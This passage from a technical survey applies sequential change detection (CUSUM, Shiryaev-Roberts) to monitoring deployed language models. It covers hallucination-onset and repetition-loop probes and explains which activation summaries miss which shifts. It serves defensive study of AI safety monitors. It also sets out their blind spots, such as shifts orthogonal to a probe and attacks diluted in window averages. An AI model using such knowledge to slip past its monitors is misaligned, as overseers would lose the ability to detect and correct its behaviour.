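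The same ratio appears in ordinary sequential testing, where the analyst knows when the data start and only has to choose between f0 and f1. Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, adds up log-likelihood ratios until the total crosses one of two limits. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) reviews the proof that such a test needs about |ln(α)|/D observations when f1 is true, where α is the small probability of wrongly choosing f1. Change detection with an ARL of γ is comparable to a test with α = 1/γ.

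A rough argument shows why no cleverer rule can avoid the delay. Suppose a rule usually raises its alarm within m observations after a change. The total log-likelihood ratio is by then about mD, so the data that set off the alarm are about exp(mD) times as probable after a change as without one. Similar data will turn up by chance about once in exp(mD) quiet stretches of m observations, and each time the rule will raise a false alarm. Its ARL is then at most about m · exp(mD). To reach an ARL of γ, the rule needs

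mD + ln(m) ≥ ln(γ).

When γ is very large, ln(m) hardly matters, and m has to be at least about ln(γ)/D.

### A shift of half a standard deviation

For a shift of μ standard deviations in the mean of normal observations, D = μ²/2, so a shift of 0.5 gives D = 0.125. A threshold of b = ln(1,000) = 6.9 guarantees an ARL of at least 1,000, and the estimated delay is then 6.9/0.125, or about 55 observations.

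That estimate is much too high. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, computed the performance for this case numerically rather than with a large-γ formula. CUSUM reaches an ARL of 1,000 with a threshold of 4.29, and its worst-case average delay is 30.6 observations. Their figures imply that a threshold of 6.9 gives an ARL of about 14,000 and a delay of about 51. A developer who uses ln(γ) therefore gets far fewer false alarms than requested, but detects the change about 20 observations later.

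A delay of 30.6 is also well below the supposed minimum of 55, which holds only for very large γ. When γ is 1,000, the ln(m) term still matters, and including it in the rough argument gives a minimum of about 28 observations.

The formula does correctly predict how much the delay grows as false alarms become rarer. Halme and Koivunen simulated the same shift of 0.5, with 5,000 runs to set each threshold. Their plot of CUSUM's worst-case delay against ln(ARL) was a straight line with a slope of 1/D, or 8 observations per unit. Making false alarms ten times rarer should then add 8 × ln(10), or 18.4, observations to the delay. In Moustakides and colleagues' exact figures, the delay rises from 30.6 at an ARL of 1,000 to 48.6 at 10,000, a difference of 18.0. So ln(γ)/D is a good way to compare designs, even though it predicts the delay of any one of them poorly.

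Lorden also bounded the part of the delay that b/D leaves out. The last observation usually takes the sum past the threshold, and *Beyond boundaries* (2024) reviews Lorden's proof that this overshoot is on average at most E[(Z^+)²]/E[Z], where Z is one step of the sum. For a shift of 0.5, this bound is 1.47. With b = 6.9, the average delay is therefore at most (6.9 + 1.47)/0.125, or 67 observations. Unlike the estimate of 55 from b/D, this is an upper limit, and its formula holds at any ARL.

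Capping the probability of ever raising a false alarm gives worse delays, which grow the later the change comes. One way to cap it at 5% is to allot 0.05/(k(k+1)) to a change at observation k, since these amounts add up to 5%. The rule then alarms when the likelihood ratio for a change at k reaches k(k+1)/0.05. For a shift of 0.5, the estimated delay is about 134 observations if the change comes at observation 1,000 and 245 if it comes at observation one million. This might suit a short trial, but few operators of a permanent service would accept delays that keep growing.

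### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal under his own criterion, meaning that the ratio of its worst-case delay to the smallest possible one tends to 1 as γ grows. George Moustakides strengthened this result in 1986 by proving that, for every γ above 1, CUSUM with its threshold set to give an ARL of exactly γ has the smallest worst-case delay of any rule with an ARL of at least γ. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) reports that CUSUM is also asymptotically optimal under Pollak's criterion. The exact optimum under that criterion was still unknown when Polunchenko and Tartakovsky wrote their review.

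These theorems assume that the observations are independent, that the analyst knows both f0 and f1, and that the change is sudden and permanent. Scores from a deployed model will rarely meet all of these conditions. Xie points out that the more relevant change for language models may be in the distribution of a score given the past, since successive interactions depend on each other.

Dependence between windows can greatly increase the false-alarm rate. The rule above, with a threshold of 4.29, has an ARL of 1,000 when windows are independent. If neighbouring windows have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further window, the ARL falls to well below 100 by a rough calculation. This is because high scores then come in runs, and CUSUM adds up the scores in each run as if they were independent evidence.

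Lai extended the theory to dependent data. The log-likelihood ratio of each observation must then be conditional on the earlier ones, so that a score predictable from the last few adds little to the sum. Under some regularity conditions, the threshold ln(γ) still works and the delay is about ln(γ)/I, where I is the long-run average evidence per observation. But the developer needs a model of how the scores depend on each other.

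### When to use another rule

The Shewhart rule raises an alarm when the log-likelihood ratio ℓ(X_n) exceeds a limit. Xie and colleagues cite proofs that it is the best rule for maximising the probability of an alarm at the first observation after the change. It is also adequate for very large changes. With normal observations, an ARL of 1,000 requires a limit of 3.09 standard deviations. If the mean rises by 4 standard deviations, the rule needs 1.2 observations on average to detect the change, so using earlier observations as well could hardly help.

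The next table gives average delays at an ARL of 1,000 and shows how slowly the rule detects small changes. Moustakides and colleagues calculated the figures for CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts, and those for the Shewhart rule follow from the normal distribution. In the "late" columns, the change comes long after monitoring began, and the developer has restarted the rule after each false alarm.

| Shift in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM, worst case | Shiryaev-Roberts, worst case | CUSUM, late | Shiryaev-Roberts, late |
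|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 967 | 818.6 | 954.6 | 682.9 | 485.1 |
| 0.1 | 717 | 243.0 | 298.5 | 206.4 | 193.5 |
| 0.5 | 209 | 30.6 | 34.1 | 28.0 | 27.4 |
| 1.0 | 55 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 9.8 | 9.6 |

The rise from 10 to 13 flags an hour in the earlier example is a shift of about 0.95 standard deviations. If the hourly counts are roughly normal, CUSUM would on average detect it in about 11 hours and raise a false alarm every six weeks.

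Pollak and Tartakovsky proved in 2009 that Shiryaev-Roberts has the smallest possible average delay for late changes. A permanent service is close to this case, since a change will usually come after months of monitoring and several false alarms. But for shifts of 0.5 or more, the gain over CUSUM is well under one observation. The choice only matters for small shifts, and at a shift of 0.01 with an ARL of 1,000, neither rule is much use because the delay is nearly as long as the time between false alarms.

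A single example can make small shifts look quicker to detect than they usually are. Xie and colleagues illustrate CUSUM with one simulated stream in which the mean rises by 0.1. With a threshold of 2, the rule raises its alarm 60 observations after the change, a delay that was short by chance. For the same shift, Moustakides and colleagues calculate that a threshold of 1.97 gives an ARL of 1,000 and an average delay of more than 200 observations.

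Shiryaev's own rule is best when the developer has a believable estimate of how often changes come. If a change is equally likely to begin at each observation, with probability ρ, the rule computes p_n, the probability that the change has already happened given the data so far. Each step has two parts:

1. Allow for a change since the last observation: q = p_(n−1) + (1 − p_(n−1))ρ.
2. Update on the new observation: p_n = qΛ_n / (qΛ_n + 1 − q).

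The rule raises an alarm when p_n reaches 1 − α. At that moment the probability that no change has happened is at most α, so the probability of a false alarm is also at most α. Shiryaev proved that if the threshold is set to make the false-alarm probability exactly α, this rule has the smallest average delay of any rule whose false-alarm probability is at most α. As ρ approaches zero, p_n/(ρ(1 − p_n)) converges to the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, so the two rules behave almost identically when changes are rare.

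Halme and Koivunen set every rule in their simulation to an ARL of 1,000. They included two versions of Shiryaev's rule, one designed for a change about every 1,000 observations and the other for a change about every 50. CUSUM had the smallest maximum delay, as Moustakides's theorem requires, but Shiryaev-Roberts and both versions of Shiryaev's rule detected later changes faster. All the rules were slowest when the change was present from the first observation, because their statistics started far from the threshold.

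This weakness matters when monitoring begins at the same time as the event that may have caused a change, such as the release of a new model version. The remedy is a head start, a starting value above zero. In their first 2009 paper, Moustakides and colleagues tested this on Shiryaev-Roberts with a shift of 0.1 and an ARL of 1,000. They started the statistic at about 211 instead of zero and raised the threshold to compensate. The delay for an immediate change fell from 298.5 to 202.8, while the delay for late changes rose from 181.4 to 202.8. This version came very close to a lower bound for Pollak's criterion, so even the optimal procedure could improve on it only slightly.

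An exponentially weighted moving average of the log-likelihood ratios also retains past evidence, and is similar to the average that Cunningham and colleagues use within a conversation. Moustakides and colleagues cite results in which its delay is about 23% longer than CUSUM's for a shift in a normal mean, even with the best choice of weights. H. Vincent Poor showed that CUSUM with ln(β) added at every step is optimal when each extra observation of delay is penalized β times as heavily as the one before, as Halme and Koivunen explain.

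### When the score is not the log-likelihood ratio

CUSUM also works with scores that are not log-likelihood ratios, such as a probe's score, which is useful because the developer rarely knows f1. The developer subtracts a reference value k from the score s and accumulates Y = s − k in place of ℓ. The average of Y has to be negative before the change and positive after it. Cooper and Meyn impose the same two conditions in their analysis of CUSUM with arbitrary steps.

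Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, gives a simple formula for the delay of such a rule:

delay ≈ ln(ARL) / (ω · E1[Y]).

E1[Y] is the average step after the change, and ω is the positive number that solves E0[exp(ωY)] = 1, where E0 is the average before the change. Because exp(ωY) has an average of 1 without a change, as a likelihood ratio does, ωY can take the place of ℓ. A threshold h on the sum of Y then gives an ARL of about exp(ωh), up to a factor that matters less as h grows, and after the change the sum needs about h/E1[Y] observations to reach h. For the true log-likelihood ratio, ω = 1 and E1[Y] = D, so the delay is again about ln(ARL)/D.

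The developer can estimate ω from past scores alone, by finding the value at which the average of exp(ωY) is 1. The shape of the score affects how quickly a change is detected, but its scale does not, since multiplying Y by ten divides ω by ten. A probe whose outputs are badly calibrated in scale can therefore detect a change as quickly as a well-calibrated one.

Recording only flags instead of full scores slows detection. Suppose a score shifts by 0.5 standard deviations, but the developer records only whether it exceeds a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate. The share of flags rises from 5% to 12.6%. The divergence between these two rates is 0.044 per observation, compared with 0.125 for the full scores, so detection takes nearly three times as long.

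Itkin proves that ω · E1[Y] can never exceed D. The theorem also states that the two are equal exactly when the score is an affine function of the log-likelihood ratio (a multiple of it plus a constant), but equality also requires the right reference value k. For example, CUSUM tuned to a shift of 1.0 uses Y = x − 0.5, for which ω = 1. If the true shift is 0.8, ω · E1[Y] is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.30, while the optimum is D = 0.8²/2 = 0.32, even though x − 0.5 is an affine function of the true log-likelihood ratio, 0.8x − 0.32. Itkin's practical choice of k, halfway between the mean scores before and after the change, reaches the optimum here.

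The loss from tuning CUSUM to the wrong shift is half the square of the error. In this example the error is 0.2, so the loss is 0.02. The next table gives the average gain per observation for two tunings.

| True shift | Optimum, D | Tuned to 1.0 | Tuned to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.031 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.275 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 1.5 | 1.125 | 1.00 | 0.625 |

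The cumulative sum has no upward drift if the true shift is half the size it was tuned to detect, and it drifts down if the shift is smaller still. Tuning to the smallest shift worth detecting is therefore safer than tuning to the most likely one.

A sum with no drift can still reach the threshold by chance, so at moderate ARLs a lack of drift lengthens the delay less than the formula implies. With an ARL of 1,000 and a true shift of 0.5, the formula gives an infinite delay for the rule tuned to 1.0, because it divides by zero. David Siegmund's approximation for such sums gives an average delay of about 39 observations, compared with 30.6 for the correctly tuned rule. The difference grows with the ARL, and at 10,000 the delays are about 73 and 48.6. If the true shift is only 0.25, the sum drifts down, and the delay at an ARL of 1,000 is about 150.

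Using the wrong f1 slows detection but doesn't weaken the guarantee on false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models* (2016) studies the case in which the analyst knows f0 but uses an incorrect f1. The ratio of the incorrect density to f0 still averages 1 before the change, so the threshold ln(γ) still guarantees an ARL of at least γ.

A wrong f0 breaks that guarantee. Suppose the developer estimates the normal mean from 100 past windows. Even if the windows are independent, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.1 standard deviations. If the true mean is higher than the estimate by that much, CUSUM tuned to a shift of 0.5 standard deviations, with its threshold set for an ARL of 1,000, will have an ARL of only about 330, so it will raise about three times as many false alarms. Rules for unknown distributions have to deal with this error.

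## Detecting where a failure begins inside one response

Change detection also applies within a single response, where the change-point is the first token of the failure, called the onset. If a model invents a date in an otherwise accurate summary, the onset is the first token of that date. A monitor that scores each token as the model writes it can raise an alarm at any point, and its delay is the number of tokens between the onset and the alarm.

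A monitor has much less data in a single response than in a service's hourly averages. The response may be only a hundred tokens long, and the failure may last only ten.

### Classifying, detecting and warning

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three tasks for such a monitor. Response classification gives one verdict on the finished text. Failure detection raises an alarm once the failure has begun. Early warning raises an alarm before the failure begins, which leaves time to stop or redirect the model.

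AUROC doesn't show whether a monitor warns early or reacts late. Researchers usually score a response by its highest token score, and AUROC compares these maxima between failing and healthy responses. The position of the maximum within the response doesn't affect the result.

De Negri and colleagues showed this with probes for repetition loops, in which a model repeats a passage until it reaches its length limit. They first shuffled a probe's scores within each response, which nobody could do in deployment because it moves scores from the end of a response to its beginning. The AUROC stayed the same, but about 95% of first alarms on looping responses now came before the loop began. Then they went back to the original scores and erased all but the highest in each response. The AUROC again stayed the same, but only 1% to 2% of first alarms came before the loop began.

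Looping can also be detected without using the text, by flagging the last token of any response that reaches the 4,096-token limit. All looping responses reach this limit and very few healthy ones do, so the rule has an AUROC of at least 0.998 on each of the three models tested. But it can't give early warning, because it raises an alarm only when the response has already ended.

The share of a response that a monitor reads before raising an alarm doesn't show how close the alarm was to the start of the harm. The monitor for harmful text in Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), *From Judgment to Interference*, reads 18% of the tokens on average and classifies responses about as well as one that reads the full text. In a 500-token response, 18% is token 90. If the harm begins at token 10, an alarm there is 80 tokens late, and if it begins at token 300, the alarm is 210 tokens early.

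### How quickly a monitor can detect a hallucination

Itkin measured how long detectors took to flag a hallucination after it began, using RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which human annotators marked the unsupported passages. The test set has 2,700 responses, 943 of which contain at least one hallucination. Each detector received 33 features per token: statistics of the text, scores from a model that judges whether one statement follows from another, and the probabilities that the generating model gave to its own tokens. None of these features are activations, so the results don't directly show how well an activation probe would do.

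Itkin set the thresholds so that each detector raised one false alarm per 100 tokens of hallucination-free text. To estimate the smallest possible delay, Itkin fitted normal distributions to the features of faithful and hallucinated tokens. The estimated Kullback-Leibler divergence between these distributions is 3.5, which gives a minimum delay of ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens, but the detectors were much slower.

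| Detector | Average delay among onsets caught, in tokens | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier, one token at a time | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a threshold | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

Most of the recurrent network's advantage over the linear classifier comes from scoring each token better, although it can also accumulate evidence across tokens much as CUSUM does. Itkin attributes about 13 tokens of the 19-token reduction in delay to the nonlinear score and 4.5 to accumulating that score with CUSUM. The network's use of context accounts for the remaining two tokens, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

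The delays in the table exclude missed onsets, and every detector misses most onsets. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay of all the tokens remaining in the response, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. Even when the fastest detector catches an onset, it often does so too late to interrupt the hallucination, which lasts about 11 tokens on average.

Itkin concludes that detecting onsets with few false alarms is intrinsically hard, but some of the misses come from too many false alarms, because Itkin counts an alarm before the onset as a miss. Raising the recurrent CUSUM's threshold cut false alarms from one per 50 tokens to one per 200 and increased the share of onsets caught from 19% to 32%. A higher threshold can't produce more alarms, so the extra catches must come from responses in which the detector had fired before the onset at the lower threshold.

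In a 120-token response with the onset halfway through, an alarm that goes off at random once per 100 tokens would "catch" the onset 25% of the time, with an average delay of about 26 tokens. The linear classifier is hardly better. The recurrent CUSUM catches about as many onsets as the random alarm but with less than half the delay, so its score does react to the hallucination.

### Why the delay is so far above the floor

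Itkin attributes most of the gap to the learned score using only a small part of the evidence in the features. By the general formula for scores that are not log-likelihood ratios, the recurrent network's score gains 0.78 units of evidence per token, compared with 3.5 in the features. This 4.5-fold difference raises the predicted delay from 1.3 to 5.9 tokens.

Simple repairs did little to improve the detector. Reshaping the score to fit the labels raised the gain only from 0.78 to 0.87. Itkin also added a feature that measures how much repeated answers to the same prompt contradict each other. This added an estimated 0.83 units of new evidence, but the retrained detector was no faster. Most of the 3.5 units come from differences in how widely the features vary, and only 0.40 from differences in their averages. Itkin argues that a cumulative sum mainly exploits a shift in the average, and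 suggests that probes of the model's internal state might provide features whose averages shift more.

Even a prediction of 5.9 tokens is only about half the observed delay of 11.5. The formula treats successive scores as independent, but neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.94. The standard correction for correlation gives about 126 tokens, which is far too long, because it assumes that detection takes much longer than the correlation lasts. No available formula predicts the delay well at this scale.

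The floor of 1.3 tokens is also doubtful, because it rests on the normal model. If that model were right, a CUSUM built from it would come close to the floor, but it took about 41 tokens, longer than any detector in the table. An estimate that doesn't assume normal distributions gives a divergence of 2.8 and a floor of 1.6 tokens. Correlation between tokens would raise the floor further. (Itkin says that this makes the reported gap a lower bound on the true one, but a higher floor would make the gap smaller.)

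Another result on RAGTruth suggests why accumulating evidence helps so little. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, tested signals from the output probabilities, such as the model's uncertainty about the next token. These signals separated the first token of a hallucination from faithful tokens with an AUROC of nearly 0.8, but they separated later tokens in the same hallucination only slightly better than chance. This could happen if many invented names are plausible but the first token of a name largely determines the rest. CUSUM theory assumes that each token after the change is equally informative. If nearly all the evidence is in one token, a detector that misses it gains little by waiting. Activations may hold more evidence about the later tokens, but Snel and Oh did not test them.

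### Warning of repetition loops

De Negri and colleagues did use activations, and they evaluated the monitor with a protocol they call PREWARN. The protocol sets the alarm threshold on validation data so that at most 5% of healthy responses raise an alarm, then runs the monitor on test data and measures the time from the onset of a loop to the first alarm. They applied it to three open models, sampling ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts. A language model marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked its labels on the test data. The onset is the first token of the first pass through the loop, before anything has repeated, so an alarm slightly after the onset can still come before a reader would notice the loop.

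They trained linear probes to give high scores starting 256 tokens before the onset. A frozen probe reads activations the model already computes. An adapted probe also retrains small additions to the layers below it, which requires a second pass through those layers. The table shows the results at the 5% setting.

| Model | Looping test responses | First alarms before onset, frozen / adapted probe | Median first alarm, frozen / adapted probe |
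|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 116 | 66% / 72% | 172 / 232 tokens before onset |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 284 | 59% / 58% | 137 / 182 tokens before onset |
| Mistral-7B | 315 | 26% / 39% | 108 / 44 tokens after onset |

The probes raised an alarm on nearly every looping response, so they still work as detectors on Mistral. Random alarms with the same 5% budget fired on only about a third of looping responses, and 17% to 34% of those alarms came before the onset. Rules based on repetition in the text, or on the model's confidence in its next token, warned little more often than random alarms. The activations of Apertus and Llama therefore seem to contain signs of a coming loop that these simpler rules do not detect.

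However, some of the early warning may come from the length of the response. On Apertus and Llama, the loop usually begins after a healthy response would have ended, and the probes flag more tokens in long healthy responses than in short ones. The frozen probes also gave less early warning on programming and medical prompts, which were absent from their training data. Only 46% of first alarms on those prompts came before the loop began on Apertus, 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral.

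The early warnings also depend on accepting a fairly high false-alarm rate. When at most 1% of healthy validation responses were allowed to raise an alarm, the median first alarm came after the onset on all three models. For the frozen probes, the delay was 38 tokens on Apertus, 250 on Llama and 300 on Mistral. Even a 5% limit could be a problem in practice. Only 3.2% of Apertus's test responses looped, so about six in ten of the responses that the frozen probe flagged were healthy, and a service that halted generation at each alarm would mostly interrupt good answers.

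A common way to suppress stray alarms is to require several flagged tokens in a row. De Negri and colleagues tried runs of 16 and 64 tokens, resetting the threshold each time to keep false alarms at 5%. Since isolated flags no longer counted, the threshold could be lower, and the probes flagged more tokens. But the first alarm did not come earlier, because it required a complete run. For one adapted probe on Apertus, the median warning fell from 214 tokens with a single flag to 177 with a run of 64. For the frozen probe on Mistral, the median delay rose from 108 to 114 tokens.

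*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports much earlier warnings of loops, on average 1,306 to 1,872 tokens ahead, depending on the model. The method scores the average activations of each sentence with a linear classifier and runs CUSUM on the scores. It caught 64% to 76% of loops in advance, but it also raised an alarm on 24% to 34% of normal responses. The paper counts tokens from the alarm to the point where the text visibly repeats, which comes later than the onset in PREWARN and so makes every warning look earlier. The results are therefore not evidence that CUSUM warns earlier than a simple threshold.

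They also found that requiring the alarm condition to persist greatly reduced the false-alarm rate, which had been between 40% and 62%. But the detector then caught fewer loops and gave less advance warning. A higher threshold would have the same effects, so to show that persistence has a benefit of its own, they would have to compare the detector with and without it at the same false-alarm rate.

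### Going back to the estimated onset

When an alarm comes late, the service can still discard the bad text if the start of the failure can be estimated. CUSUM's last reset to zero is one such estimate. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding*, used it with a small model solving mathematics problems. Their monitor combines a measure of repetition with signals from the output probabilities. After an alarm, the system rewinds to 64 tokens before the last reset and generates again with settings that discourage repetition.

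On 500 problems, each attempted three times, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 56.4%. The estimated onset may have contributed little to this gain, because in a test with one attempt per problem, always rewinding 1,024 tokens gave 284 correct answers, compared with 281 for rewinding to the estimate. On a harder set of problems, the system gave no improvement. The problems had no annotated onsets, so the accuracy of the estimates is unknown.

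### False alarms per token and per response

Itkin's false-alarm rate of 1% per token is about 100 times looser than PREWARN's rate of 5% per response. An alarm that flags tokens at random would raise a false alarm on 5% of the healthy responses in the PREWARN data if it flagged about one token in 10,000.

Responses in Itkin's data have about 120 tokens, so at one false alarm per 100 tokens, a clean response gets 1.2 false alarms on average. If the alarms were independent, 70% of clean responses would have at least one, but they probably cluster, which would lower this share. Itkin chose a per-token rate because the delay bound uses the same unit, and warns that a rate of 1% per response would be about 120 times stricter.

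To match PREWARN's false-alarm rate of 5% of clean responses, the detectors in Itkin's experiment could raise only about one false alarm per 2,300 tokens. The theoretical minimum delay would rise only from 1.3 to 2.2 tokens, since it depends on the logarithm of the average number of tokens between false alarms. The predicted delay for the learned score would rise from 5.9 to 9.9 tokens. The real delay would probably be about twice that, so most hallucinations would be over before the alarm. The strictest setting Itkin tested was one false alarm per 200 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a monitor would perform at PREWARN's rate.

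Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, count false alarms per entity, such as a name, date or citation. Their linear activation probe on Llama-3.3-70B caught 65% of invented entities in long answers while flagging 10% of the genuine ones. Because a long answer can contain many entities, these results are less favorable than they look beside the 24% to 40% of onsets in Itkin's table. With 20 genuine entities per answer and independent flags, 88% of completely accurate answers would contain at least one false flag. Obeso and colleagues also tested a rule that stops the model at the first flagged token and makes it decline to answer. They report that reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way lost about half of the correct answers, which they judge impractical.

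Converting results between different units exactly requires knowing how long the responses are and how false alarms cluster. Response length also matters when one service uses the same threshold on both short and long responses. At one false alarm per 2,300 tokens, a monitor interrupts about 5% of clean 120-token answers, but if false alarms are independent, it interrupts 82% of clean answers that run to 4,000 tokens. A developer who calibrates on short answers therefore needs a new threshold before using the same probe on long reasoning or agent sessions.

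## Which summary of the activations to track

CUSUM and similar rules need a stream of numbers, so the developer first has to reduce each response's activations to a summary. A poor summary can make some changes undetectable however long the rule runs.

### Four summaries

Suppose a window, such as an hour of traffic, contains n responses. For each response i, we average the activations over tokens to get one vector h_i with d entries, and the probe gives it a score s_i.

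The mean score of the window, (1/n) Σ s_i, is best at detecting a small shift in every response, like the rise of 0.02 in the earlier example of 1,000 requests an hour. But if an attacker replaces five of those requests, which would have scored 0.08 each, with ones that score 0.95, the mean rises by only 0.004, less than its ordinary variation from hour to hour.

The share of scores above a threshold c is (1/n) Σ 1[s_i > c], where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If c normally flags one request in 1,000, the five attacks raise the hourly count from about 1 to about 6, and chance alone would produce six or more in only one hour in 1,700. The share doesn't change when scores move but stay below c. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) avoids choosing c by using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest difference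 between the recent and past shares over all thresholds. This statistic covers the whole range of scores but is insensitive to rare events, since five requests in 1,000 can change it by at most 0.005.

Feature rates extend the idea of a share to thousands of directions. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a long list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any one vector. *LangFIR* (2026) gives the standard formula, f(h) = ReLU(Wh + b), where W and b are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Feature j fires when its entry is positive, so its rate is the share of the n vectors on which it fires, (1/n) Σ 1[f_j(h_i) > 0]. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept, so a change in its rate can suggest what has changed, even if nobody anticipated it. The rates miss changes in how strongly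 a feature fires, and anything in the vector that the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

Rare features need a very long baseline. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with artificial data, uses a power law for its features' firing probabilities because the frequencies of concepts in natural text follow one. At 1,000 requests an hour, a feature that fires once in 100,000 requests fires about once every four days. Estimating its rate to within 10% takes about 100 firings, or more than a year of traffic.

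The last summary is a distance on the whole vector, which comes in three main versions. The Mahalanobis distance,

√((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

measures how far h lies from the baseline mean μ in units of the normal variation, which the covariance matrix Σ describes. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses it on the averaged activations of a safety filter to flag unfamiliar prompts. The nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from h to the k-th closest vector in a stored sample of normal traffic, which suits traffic that falls into several clusters. Neither distance says in which direction h has moved.

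The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two whole samples, with x standing for recent vectors and y for baseline ones:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

The kernel k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) is near 1 for vectors that are close together and near 0 for vectors that are far apart, and σ sets what counts as close. With this kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so a test based on the MMD can detect any change in distribution given enough data.

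### The evidence a single score loses

Reducing a vector to a score can lose evidence of a change but can't add any. This is the data-processing inequality. To derive it, let D_h be the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of vectors after and before the change, and D_s the divergence between the distributions of scores. Then

D_h = D_s + R,

where R is the average divergence that remains among vectors with the same score. R can't be negative, so D_s is at most D_h. Since the detection delay is roughly ln(γ)/D, losing evidence means waiting longer.

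Suppose a linear probe reads activations that are normal with covariance Σ, and the change adds a fixed vector δ to all of them. Then D_h = ½ δᵀΣ⁻¹δ and D_s = ½ (w·δ)²/(wᵀΣw), where w is the probe's weight vector. The fraction of the evidence that the score retains is D_s/D_h = cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the shift and the probe's direction after rescaling the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. At 60 degrees, the score retains a quarter of the evidence, and detection takes about four times as long.

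A probe's score does not change when the activations shift at a right angle to the probe's weights. The toy probe from the first section had weights (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and gave the token (2, −1, 0.5) a score of 0.13. If an update to the model adds (1, 0, 2) to every activation, this token becomes (3, −1, 2.5). The extra 0.8 from the first entry cancels the extra −0.8 from the third, so w·h is still 1.1 and the score is still 0.13. Every other token also keeps its score, so no threshold or cumulative sum applied to the scores can detect the shift.

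Angles close to 90 degrees are likely to be common. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a shift in a random direction has an average cos²θ of 1/4,096. Real shifts aren't random, but there is no reason to expect a cyber-misuse probe to respond when a model starts flattering its users. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) tested a similar relation on truthfulness, gender and general text classification tasks. A probe's AUROC on a new dataset was close to a linear function of the covariance-weighted cosine between its direction and the direction of a probe trained on that dataset.

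### The price of tracking the whole vector

A distance on the whole vector responds to a shift at a right angle to the probe as strongly as to any other, but it also includes the noise from all d directions. One way to apply it to a window is to measure how far the window's mean vector h̄ lies from the baseline:

n (h̄ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h̄ − μ).

With normal activations and no change, this averages d with a standard deviation of √(2d). A shift of δ standard deviations adds nδ².

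Llama Guard 3, one of the safety classifiers that Leong tested, has a vector size of d = 4,096. If its activations shift by half a standard deviation along the probe's direction, the mean probe score moves by four standard errors after 64 responses. The distance of the mean vector from the center needs about 1,450 responses to move as clearly. The average squared distance of single responses needs about two million, because a slight move in one of 4,096 directions hardly changes how far a single vector is from the center. If the shift is at a right angle to the probe's direction instead, the probe never detects it, and the other two figures stay the same.

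These figures assume that the developer knows μ and Σ exactly. Estimating a normal mean to within 0.1 standard deviations takes about 100 independent responses for one score, but about 410,000 for a vector with 4,096 entries. The sample covariance can't be inverted with fewer than 4,097 vectors. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) tests alternative covariance estimators designed for small samples, at 768 dimensions.

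Whole-vector summaries also react to changes that don't matter. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that rewording a request can activate a different combination of features without changing what is asked. Some of these differences recurred in a consistent direction in 27 autoencoders across eight language models. If a large customer edits the template its software wraps around every question, many feature rates could change at once even if people are asking for the same things.

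*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed to avoid choosing between a narrow score and a broad one. It continually trains a classifier to separate recent items from older ones, then uses the classifier to score the next item. The monitor still reduces each item to one number, but it learns from the stream which direction to track. The paper uses embeddings (vectors that a separate model computes from the finished text or image) rather than the activations of the model being monitored.

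On three datasets, these adaptive monitors generally detected changes faster than fixed ones, including one that tracked distance from the center of the baseline. The best representation depended on the change. When the share of restaurant reviews mentioning ambiance rose from 52% to 88%, the fastest monitor tracked answers to yes/no questions that a language model had proposed. When an update changed the whole structure of AI-written medical notes, a monitor on raw embeddings was faster than the question-based one. Monitors on sparse autoencoder features were never among the two fastest. A fixed direction derived from text about ambiance was also slow, so even a developer who guesses the right concept may get the direction wrong.

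### From tokens to one number

Combining tokens loses further evidence. Kramár and colleagues compared several ways to combine them in probes that look for cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Here, z_j is the probe's value at token j before the sigmoid.

- The mean probe averages z_j over the prompt.
- The moving-average probe computes E_j = 0.5 z_j + 0.5 E_(j−1) and takes the highest E_j.
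- The attention probe takes a weighted average, Σ a_j v_j / Σ a_j. The weights a_j and values v_j both depend on the activations, so the probe learns which tokens to count. It adds up several such averages, called heads.
- MultiMax replaces each head's average with the highest v_j.
- The rolling attention probe computes the weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest.

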